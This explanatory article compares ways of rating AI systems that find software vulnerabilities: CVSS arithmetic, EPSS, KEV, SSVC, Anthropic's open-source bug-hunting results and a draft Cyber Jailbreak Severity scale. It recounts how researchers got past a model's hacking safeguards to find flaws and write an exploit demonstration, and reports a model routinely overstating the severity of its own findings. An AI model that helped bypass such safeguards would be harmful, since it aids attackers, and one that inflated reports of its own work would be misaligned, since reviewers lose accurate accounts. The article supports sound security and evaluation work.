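# How to rate AI systems that find and exploit software vulnerabilities: alternatives to severity scores

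## What does a severity score measure?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do things the program's owner did not permit, such as reading private records or running commands on a company's server. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses the flaw to do so. People have long found vulnerabilities by reading code and by feeding programs malformed input until something breaks. AI models can now do some of this work, and some can write exploits. Software makers, governments and AI developers therefore need to judge how good a given system is at finding and exploiting flaws, and how much to worry about it.

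Security teams already have severity scores, which rate how much harm a single flaw could do if someone exploited it. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit, owns and manages it.

### From discovery to an installed fix

A researcher, a criminal or an automated tool finds a flaw in a piece of software. A finder who means well reports it privately to the software's maker, who checks the report and writes a patch, which is a corrected version of the code. Until a fix exists, the flaw is called a zero-day. At some point in this process, it gets a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number such as CVE-2026-76460. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains that the bodies that assign these numbers can be software vendors,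 open-source projects, research groups or companies that run bug bounties (paid rewards for reports). The maker then publishes the patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

Organisations are slow to install patches. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes CISA officials citing Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, which found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. These flaws had the strongest case for quick repair. A published patch also helps attackers locate the flaw, and CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an order to federal agencies, warns that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

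### How CVSS arrives at a number

CVSS versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in use. The arithmetic is easier to follow in 3.1, where an analyst answers eight questions about the flaw and each answer selects a fixed weight or a formula.

Take a flaw of September 2026 in Cisco's Identity Services Engine, a product that controls which people and devices may join a corporate network. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround*, weak authentication checks let a remote attacker with no account send a crafted request, get past the management interface and run commands as root, the all-powerful account on the machine. Cisco scored it 10.0. Under version 3.1 very few combinations of answers produce a 10.0, so the score and the description together fix what the answers must be:

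| Metric | Question for the analyst | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where can an attacker strike? | Across a network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Must conditions outside the attacker's control line up? | No | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | Does the attacker need an account first? | No | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Must a victim click or open something? | No | 0.85 |
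| Scope | Can the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component? | Yes | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality | How much secret data leaks? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| Availability | How much can the attacker shut down? | High | 0.56 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US standards institute, turns these weights into a score in three steps. Exploitability is a constant times the first four weights:

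$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.89$$

The three losses combine as though they overlapped:

$$1 - (1 - 0.56)^3 \approx 0.915$$

One total loss gives 0.56, two give 0.81 and all three give 0.915, so each further kind of damage adds less than the one before. Because the damage can spread, a longer formula converts that figure into an impact score:

$$7.52 \times (0.915 - 0.029) - 3.25 \times (0.915 - 0.02)^{15} \approx 6.05$$

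The base score is 1.08 times the sum of impact and exploitability, capped at 10. Here the sum is about 9.94, and the product is about 10.7, so the score is 10.0. If the damage could not spread beyond the component, a simpler formula would apply (6.42 × 0.915 + 3.89), and the same flaw would score 9.8 after rounding up.

NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* classes CVSS scores of 9.0 and above as critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium and anything lower as low. It also states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The constants in the CVSS equation are less exact than they look. According to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the equation only approximates a rank order of severity. A flaw that scores 8 should therefore be worse than one that scores 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. NIST (2022) tested the equation's validity by comparing it with the expert opinion of CVSS's own maintainers.

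The base score also deliberately leaves out circumstances. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* bases it on characteristics that stay constant over time, and assumes the "reasonable worst case impact" wherever the software runs. Two further groups of metrics adjust the score. The temporal group (replaced by a smaller "threat" group in version 4.0) multiplies the base score by factors for the state of exploit code, the existence of a fix and confidence in the report, none of which exceeds 1. For the Cisco flaw, the official patch has a factor of 0.95, which lowers the score to 9.5. Attackers were already using the flaw, but this doesn't raise the score because the base score already assumes it. Even with all three factors at their lowest, the score drops by only about a fifth.

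The environmental group lets an operator answer the questions again for its own machines, and give more or less weight to secrecy, integrity and availability according to what each machine does. A company that had walled off the Cisco management interface inside a separate administrative network could change the attack vector from "network" to "adjacent", which has a weight of 0.62. The score would then be 9.7 before the temporal factors, which is still critical. Version 4.0 replaced the formula with a table of expert-ranked groups, but it still assumes the worst case. Under its specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, any threat or environmental metric that the analyst leaves blank counts as the worst case, so a base score on its own describes the flaw in the least favourable setting. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*,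 from the working group behind the standard (the CVSS SIG), strongly recommends filling in these metrics.

### Evidence about attackers

Most published flaws see no recorded attack in a given month, and CVSS offers little help in guessing which ones will. FIRST's other system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), is an attempt to guess. It is a machine-learning model that estimates, for every published CVE, the probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025)

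The inputs to the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) include the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and public exploit code, according to an empirical study of how scoring systems disagree. New EPSS scores come out daily.

The developers train the model on recorded attacks but keep recent sightings out of the daily predictions. FIRST gives two reasons in its FAQ. One is that commercial partners supply the attack data, and scores that tracked it closely would give away what those partners sell. The other is that sensors miss many attacks, and when the developers did include recent sightings, the model learned to give a very low score to any flaw without one. FIRST therefore advises letting firm evidence of an attack override EPSS.

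Because EPSS yields a probability, its scores combine. Ten independent flaws with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that attackers will try at least one within the month (1 − 0.95¹⁰). *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) stretches the 30-day figure to a year in the same way:

$$P_{365} = 1 - (1 - P_{30})^{365/30}$$

A 5% monthly chance becomes a 46% chance over a year if the risk stays constant, which is a strong assumption for a score that can change every day.

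Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares version 4 of EPSS with a common rule of thumb, "fix everything at CVSS 7 or higher". The CVSS rule selected about 121,000 of some 239,000 scored flaws, or 50.7%. These included 74.6% of the flaws that attackers exploited in the following 30 days, but only about 6% of the selected flaws were attacked. An EPSS cut-off that caught roughly the same share of exploited flaws selected only about 14,000, or 6% of the total, and 47% of those were attacked. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, the 2023 paper on version 3, put the share of CVSS-selected flaws that were attacked at 6.5%. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because the people who build EPSS ran both comparisons and attacks that no sensor recorded were not counted, but the gap is wide enough that even sizeable errors would not close it.

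EPSS does not measure how much damage an attack would do. It also covers only flaws with a published CVE, so a flaw that an AI system has just found has no EPSS score.

Whereas EPSS forecasts exploitation, CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV) records it. To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE number, a clear remedy, and reliable evidence that someone has used it in a real attack. Failed attempts count, even against a decoy machine, but scanning for the flaw and researchers' demonstration exploits do not. These conditions keep the catalogue short. A 2025 version held 1,371 entries.

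Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published the first version in 2019, a year after criticising CVSS. The user answers a few questions: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker can automate the attack, whether a successful attack gives partial or total control, and how much depends on the system. The answers lead to an action, which in CISA's version ranges from monitoring the flaw to acting at once. A company that writes patches and a hospital that installs them face different decisions, so they use different trees.

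CISA's June 2026 order takes a similar approach. It sets federal agencies' patching deadlines using four variables, none of which is the CVSS score: whether the machine faces the public internet, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* reports that agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four criteria within three days and then check for intruders. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that meeting three of the four is enough for the three-day limit. At one agency CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell under that limit and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. The Cisco flaw entered KEV on 16 September, and agencies had until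 19 September to fix it on exposed machines.

### Fewer second opinions

Many defenders take their CVSS scores from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. Until 15 April 2026, NIST tried to analyse every CVE, adding a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST (2026) attributed the change to growth in submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind.

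NIST now prioritizes the flaws with the most potential for widespread harm. It still lists the rest, labeled "lowest priority", but sets no date for analyzing them, though anyone can email to ask that a flaw be scheduled. NIST also moved its backlog of unprocessed entries from before March 2026 into this unscheduled group. That backlog never included flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

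NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when a CVE's submitter has already supplied one. The submitter is often the vendor, as with Cisco, so for many flaws the only routine score will come from the company that made the flawed product. NIST does not name AI as a cause of the surge in CVE submissions, but anything that speeds up discovery adds to a queue that was already too long for the people who check the scores.

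### A flaw, a jailbreak and an ability

CVSS, EPSS, KEV and SSVC all apply to a known flaw in a particular product. Arguments about AI and hacking often confuse such flaws with jailbreaks and with a model's ability to find and exploit flaws. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets past a model's safeguards, so that the model gives help its developer meant it to refuse. A model's ability to find and exploit flaws exists whether or not its safeguards work.

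The Cisco flaw scores 10.0 whether a student finds it by hand or an attacker finds it with a jailbroken model. The score therefore doesn't measure how bad the jailbreak is, which depends on factors such as how reliably it works and how capable the model is. The proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale attempts to grade those factors. The score is also the same whether a model finds the flaw on its first attempt or its ten-thousandth, so it doesn't measure the model's ability. Measuring that requires knowing how many flaws the model finds, in how many attempts, at what cost and with how many false alarms.

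The names of scoring systems add to the confusion. AIVSS, from the software-security foundation OWASP, rates flaws in AI systems rather than the systems' ability to hack.

Adding up the severity scores of every flaw a model finds doesn't measure the model's ability either. FIRST's FAQ rules out combining CVSS scores, and a total of 50 for ten flaws scored 5.0 would have no meaning. EPSS probabilities can be combined, but they estimate how likely attackers are to exploit flaws that are already public, while a system that hunts for new flaws finds them before they are public.

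## What does severity miss when an AI searches for bugs at scale?

Suppose two AI systems each make 1,000 attempts to find flaws in the same web server. One finds a single critical flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8, and the other finds 200 different medium-severity flaws, each with a score of 5.3. Anyone judging which system is better at finding bugs, or which is more dangerous, has to compare results like these.

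A ranking by worst flaw puts the first system ahead because of one success. If its true success rate is one in 1,000, a repeat of the 1,000 attempts would find nothing 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and the ranking would then flip. The other system succeeds in a fifth of its attempts, so its result would hardly change.

The worst-flaw ranking also doesn't account for chaining, in which an attacker uses one flaw to create the conditions that another needs. For example, one of the 200 medium flaws might let a stranger save a file in a certain folder on the server, but not run it. Another might let a stranger make the server run any program in that folder, which does little harm while the folder holds only the vendor's own programs. Each scores 5.3 because it does limited damage of one kind. A stranger who uses both can upload a program and run it, which gives the same control as the 9.8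 flaw. The maximum and the average of the two scores are both 5.3, and the sum is 10.6, which is above the scale's maximum of 10.

Real attacks also combine flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes how Anthropic, the AI developer, gained full control of a Linux machine by combining two flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. One was already known, and the other was in the part of the kernel that schedules network traffic. Whether flaws combine depends on where they are. Two hundred flaws in one server make 19,900 pairs, most of them useless to an attacker, while 200 flaws in 200 unrelated programs offer far fewer chances to combine them.

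Adding up the scores gives 1,060 for the second system's 200 medium flaws and 9.8 for the first system's single flaw, a lead of about 108 to 1. But CVSS scores only rank flaws, so that lead depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If each extra point stood for ten times the harm, the single flaw would outweigh the 200 medium ones by about 158 to 1. Both scales put individual flaws in the same order, so the scores give no basis for choosing between the two totals. A system can also raise its total by reporting trivial flaws or the same flaw twice.

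### Anthropic's open-source campaign

In February 2026 Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The May counts below come from Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The November totals (Anthropic, 2026) also include findings by other Claude models, so the second column doesn't measure Mythos Preview alone.

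| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed in the project's own code | 97 | 629 |

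Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had scanned more than 1,000 projects by May. The dashboard text quoted by Coopersmith in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) shows that Anthropic had sent reports to 281 projects, a figure some press accounts mistakenly gave as the number scanned. By November, Anthropic had sent reports to 680 projects.

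Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that the model produced, before anyone checked it. Six outside firms then take candidates from the list, try to reproduce each one, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers.

Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by May, of which only 467 had gone through review. Anthropic sent the other 1,129 unchecked at the maintainers' request, and it warns that some may be false. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* mistakenly calls all 1,596 "verified". In May, more than a thousand confirmed flaws were still unreported.

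Maintainers had fixed 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. These percentages somewhat understate the model's success because many reports were recent, projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and maintainers have limited time. The report counts, however, overstate it. Three of Anthropic's totals fell between October and November, after it found that many reported findings duplicated its own earlier ones and stopped counting the duplicates.

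A severity score doesn't show how well a finding has been verified. An unchecked hypothesis that the model labels critical looks the same in a list as a critical flaw that an outside firm has reproduced.

### Does 90.8% hold for the unreviewed candidates?

If the 1,900 reviewed candidates were a random sample of all 23,019, the 90.8% figure would be accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points, and about 20,900 of the 23,019 would be real vulnerabilities. Echo, a software supply chain company, thinks a random sample is unlikely and suspects that the figure describes only the best candidates, according to Help Net Security.

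Anthropic's own numbers support the first half of that claim. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its candidates high or critical, and by May reviewers had assessed 1,752 of them. They had assessed only about 150 of the 16,817 candidates it rated medium or low, which is less than 1%. So roughly nine in ten reviews went to the top-rated quarter of candidates.

It is harder to tell whether this selection made the model look more precise than it is. Reviewers found that 1,587 of the 1,752 top-rated candidates (90.6%) were real. If those candidates all belong to the 1,900, the other 148 were rated lower, and 139 of them (94%) were real. On these figures, choosing by severity did not raise the precision. Choosing by quality of evidence could still have raised it, for instance if the firms received candidates with a reproducible crash first and hypotheses without supporting evidence were left unreviewed.

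The later count is somewhat reassuring. Firms reviewed another 4,476 candidates between May and November and confirmed about 96% of them, so precision had not fallen as they reviewed more. But newer models contributed to that result, Anthropic still chose which candidates to send, and 31,590 candidates still had no outside review.

The overall precision depends almost entirely on how many of the unreviewed candidates are real. It would be 53% if half of May's 21,119 unreviewed candidates were real, and 26% if a fifth were. Anthropic could narrow this range with little effort by reviewing a random sample of 400 of them, which would be enough to estimate the precision to within about five points.

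Precision may also differ a lot between projects. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Mythos Identifies Low-Severity Vulnerability in cURL*, which summarizes a report by the German outlet Heise, covers a scan of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, judged three of the five findings false, one an ordinary bug, and one a low-severity vulnerability. Five findings are too few to estimate a rate, but the share that were real was far below the nine in ten a project manager might have expected.

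Even a confirmed finding may not help the maintainers. Anthropic's "true positives" include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code isn't normally reachable.

### How the model rated its own findings

Mythos Preview also assigns a severity to each finding. Echo compared these ratings with independent CVSS scores and the maintainers' judgments for the 27 published findings that had CVE numbers. The model had rated eight critical, 15 high, four medium and none low. The comparison ratings were one critical, 16 high, eight medium and two low. Fourteen of the model's ratings did not match, and 13 of those were too high, including seven of the eight "critical" ratings.

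The model's rating was too high in 13 of the 14 mismatches. In seven of those 13, the model had chosen critical, the highest rating, so any error had to be an overstatement. Of the other seven mismatches, six were also too high. The model rated only one flaw too low, in jq, a tool for processing data files.

One of the overstated flaws was in Temporal Server, which runs long, multi-step jobs for several teams or customers and keeps each group's jobs in a separate "namespace". Anthropic's report to the maintainers, *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), explains that the server checked a namespace's ID but then acted on a name that the attacker could choose. An attacker could therefore interfere with or delete other groups' jobs. The model found the flaw by reading the code, rated it critical, and did not include a working demonstration.

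Temporal agreed that the flaw was real but gave it a low severity score of 2.3. Temporal's *Cross Namespace Access via Batch Operation* (2026) lists what an attacker would need: an account with write access to one namespace, the ID of a specific job in the victim's namespace, and a server whose internal components have authority across namespaces. Temporal also judged that no data would leak. It had reasons to be lenient, since the flaw was in its own product and also affected its cloud service. The score also depends on the version of CVSS, and Temporal used 4.0. Equivalent answers in version 3.1 give medium scores that are still far from critical, either 4.2 or 4.9 depending on whether the damage counts as spreading beyond the vulnerable component.

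Help Net Security's other case is a flaw in MinIO, which stores files across a group of servers. The model rated the flaw critical, an outside firm rated it high, and MinIO settled on medium. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42600* (2026) explains that the attacker must already hold a token signed with the cluster's root password. The attacker can then read files outside the folders MinIO is supposed to use. Anyone with that token already has access to the storage system, so they gain much less from the flaw than an outsider would.

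VulnCheck, a security company, also found that Claude gave higher severity ratings than maintainers did. Of the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity bands, while maintainers put 51.3% there.

The outside firms agreed with Claude much more often. Anthropic's November comparison covers 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Exact agreement |
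|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 56% |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 96% |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 91% |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 79% |

The two ratings agreed 88% of the time overall. Where they differed, Claude's was too high 169 times and too low 56 times. "Critical" was again Claude's least reliable label.

The 88% probably overstates the model's accuracy. Of the valid findings that Claude rated high or critical, reviewers had kept only 69% in those two bands as of May, compared with 96% in the November table. Better models may explain part of the rise. However, the table includes only findings in the disclosure ledger, where Anthropic lists what it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic gives priority to critical and high findings, so one that a firm had cut from high to low was less likely to reach the table.

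Human experts disagree about severity too. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) compares its analysts' answers to the eight CVSS questions with the answers submitted with each flaw. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Fedora Project as of 05/12/2026* (2026) shows a match on 250 of 320 answers, and its *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Apache Software Foundation as of 03/06/2026* (2026) shows a match on 251 of 320, both about 78%. One different answer can move a flaw into another severity band, so some of Echo's 14 mismatches would probably have occurred with a human rater. Ordinary disagreement doesn't as easily explain why the model so often rated flaws too high.

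### Why language models rate flaws too high

In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (October 2026) asked eight language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to score the severity of flaws described in 240 public reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform. They chose reports for which the software's maker and the person who reported the flaw had agreed on every CVSS answer, and they tested four styles of prompt.

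The best combinations of model and prompt put 49.58% of the reports in the right severity band. Always answering "medium" would have been right 39.17% of the time. Further training on about 4,000 other reports raised one small model to 56.25%, but the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is optimistic. Every combination of model and prompt rated at least 45% of the reports as more severe than they were. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

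To find out why, the researchers read the models' reasoning on four reports. One report described a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker could use it to plant login keys. The flaw itself discloses no data, so the agreed answer for confidentiality was "none". All the models that gave a usable answer chose "high", because they treated what an attacker might do next as something the report had shown.

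The models also wrongly treated extensive damage as a change in scope, which CVSS defines as damage that crosses into something under a different authority. In one example from the CVSS specification, a Microsoft Word flaw exposes all of a computer's system files. The scope is unchanged because Word and those files fall under the same authority, but all eight models rated it as changed, which raises the score.

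When a report left something out, the models tended to assume the worst. Feng and his co-authors point out that a high score needs only one plausible route to serious harm, while a low score requires that no worse route exists, and a report seldom contains proof of that. The Temporal rating looks like an error of this kind, since the model could not have learned from the code alone how operators configure their servers or how easily an attacker could learn a job's ID. The worst-case assumption built into CVSS is also partly responsible.

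Some mistakes were arithmetic errors. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-405B both gave 9.8 for a set of answers that produces 10.0, the same answers as for the Cisco flaw. Such errors can be removed by having the model answer the questions and a calculator compute the score.

Most of the models in the study are much weaker than Mythos Preview, and they were judging reports written by people who earn more for severe flaws and so have a reason to exaggerate. The researchers also tested a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, on the four reports they used as examples. With access to a calculator and the CVSS specification, it got all the arithmetic right. But one report described a website that let users change their email address without entering a password, and the model inferred a full account takeover, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. After a rewrite that separated what the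 reporter had shown from what they had claimed, the model scored it 4.2.

It is unclear which of those scores is better. Huntr had published a score of 8.1 for the same flaw, while the National Vulnerability Database had published 3.5, and the two sources disagreed on three of the four reports. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be cases where experts would also disagree.

### What severity still sorts

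Inflated ratings can still be useful for deciding what to check first. In Anthropic's November comparison, the firms judged 189 findings to be critical, and Claude had rated 170 of them critical. A team that started with the 302 findings Claude rated critical would have checked 16% of all findings and seen 90% of the critical ones, along with 132 that were less serious.

Severity also matters when comparing whole systems, because a count treats every flaw alike. The campaign found several flaws in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that Anthropic says billions of devices use. One, rated critical, let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. Another, rated low, caused the library to write two bytes past the end of a block of memory. If the second system's 200 flaws were all like the two-byte one and could not be combined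 into a more serious attack, most people would rightly worry more about the system that found the single flaw rated 9.8.

Severity labels help less when thousands of flaws share them. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked* (2026) reports about 1,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders also need to know which affected machines an attacker can reach. Help Net Security gives a hypothetical example from the security company Tuskira, in which a critical flaw in nginx, a common web server, appears to threaten 1,200 installations. Only three of them have the vulnerable feature switched on, face the public internet without requiring a login, and lack a firewall that might block the attack. Those three need emergency work, but all 1,200 have the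 same severity score.

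## How does the proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale work?

Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a scale for jailbreaks in June 2026, after one led to the suspension of two of Anthropic's models. They drafted a separate scale because severity scores don't rate jailbreaks.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of Amazon's report, the US government placed export controls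 on both models on 12 June, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. In its tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. But there was no accepted scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic argues that without one, developers are unsure which jailbreaks to fix first and governments when to step in. It started work on a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and in early July it published a first draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

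### The four axes

Anthropic's draft scale rates a jailbreak on four axes. Two of them, capability gain and breadth, describe what the attacker gets. The other two, ease of weaponization and discoverability, describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real-world harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing that existing tools can't already do | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
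| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the same technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill separate the technique from a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted reporter keeps | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

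Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on how well the attacker needs to know language models. A jailbreak scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization if only a very experienced prompter can operate it but it yields exploits a professional would struggle to write.

Anthropic also distinguishes jailbreaks by breadth when it sets its safeguards. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones, and many jailbreaks unlock only these probably harmless requests. Others unlock one harmful behaviour, and a "universal" jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic reported on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

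### From four scores to one level

The four scores add up to an initial level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless example of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, rates CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

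Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the axis scores fits that intention if each axis is roughly logarithmic, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. If one point on any axis stood for a threefold increase in danger, a jailbreak that scored one point higher on two axes would be nine times as dangerous. Anthropic claims only that the scale is "logarithmic in spirit", so a CJS-4 jailbreak is much worse than a CJS-2, but the scores can't be used to calculate how many times worse.

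If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the draft rates it CJS-0 and scoring stops. Without this exception, a jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing new could still get a higher rating under a plain sum because it is broad, easy to use and public.

The calculated level is also a minimum. Reviewers may raise it if they think the four axes understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

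- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no way to block the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak combines with other unfixed problems into something materially worse.

The rule stops a developer from calculating "high" and announcing "medium", but the developer also chooses the four scores that go into the sum. A reviewer who wants a lower level can get it without overriding the result, by giving a 2 for capability gain where someone else would have given a 3.

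If reviewers routinely raise levels to be safe, programmers and defenders will have more of their legitimate work blocked. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how fast to respond, and the response is often a stricter filter. After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

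### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the logging component Log4j, which a huge number of Java programs use. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* reports that about 10% of digital assets were vulnerable and gives the flaw's CVSS score as 10, the maximum.

Anthropic imagines three jailbreaks that each get a model to find the same vulnerability, Log4Shell. Two happen in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreaks are severe. The third happens today. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the model gives an attacker no capability gain and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

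The 2021 date is slightly awkward because some people already knew of Log4Shell that year. Researchers found it in November, and Apache, which maintains Log4j, released a patch in December. But the example still works for any flaw that nobody has found yet.

Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10, and it should be, because a company that never updated Log4j is about as exposed as it was in 2021 and its security team needs to know that. The model's developer uses the CJS level to judge whether blocking this jailbreak would make attackers less capable, which it wouldn't for Log4Shell today.

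Anthropic makes the same comparison when it decides what Fable 5 may do. It aims to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Requests to find vulnerabilities that those models can find fall into a lower-risk group, and Anthropic allows much of that group.

A moving baseline can hide gradual change. Suppose developers release ten models, each a little better at finding flaws than the last, and someone jailbreaks each one. Each jailbreak offers only a small gain over the previous model, so it gets a low score for capability gain. Yet attackers with the tenth model can do far more than attackers with the first. The CJS level is useful for deciding whether a single jailbreak needs an urgent response, but a series of low levels is not evidence that attackers' capabilities have stayed the same.

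How closely the weaker tools match the jailbroken model also matters. Anthropic's tests of the Amazon jailbreak showed that other models could find the same flaws. But if another model finds a given flaw in one attempt out of 50 and the jailbroken model finds it every time, the jailbroken model is much more useful to an attacker with a long list of targets. A fair comparison would give both models the same search budget.

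By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score zero or close to it on capability gain, which would put it at or near the bottom of the scale. Anthropic's proposed scale therefore supports its own view of an incident in which it lost nearly three weeks of sales. The comparison is sensible, but Anthropic's stake in the result is a reason to want someone else to repeat it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, otherwise sceptical of the company's motives, agrees that the jailbreak was minor "at most".

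### How much of the volume problem does it cover?

CVSS does not measure how many flaws a system finds, how many of its reports are false, or how much work the findings create. CJS covers some of this on the attacker's side.

False reports lower a jailbreak's capability gain. Suppose two jailbreaks each get a model to produce 1,000 candidate vulnerabilities. With the first, 900 are real, so a novice could pick almost any of them. With the second, 20 are real, and recognising them takes knowledge of software security. The draft gives the second jailbreak a lower capability gain because the attacker has to supply the expert judgment that the model was supposed to replace.

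This adjustment applies only when sorting the output takes expertise. If the attacker can automatically run each exploit against a copy of the target and keep the ones that work, weeding out the 980 false candidates takes computer time but no skill. The second jailbreak would then be nearly as good as the first, and under the draft's wording its score should hardly drop. As automatic checking improves, precision will affect CJS scores less.

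Breadth only partly measures scale. A technique that works against many targets scores higher than one that works against a single flaw. But two jailbreaks that work on the same ten kinds of flaw get the same breadth score, even if one yields a working exploit for every $50 of computing and the other for every $5,000. An attacker with $100,000 to spend would get 2,000 exploits from the first jailbreak and 20 from the second.

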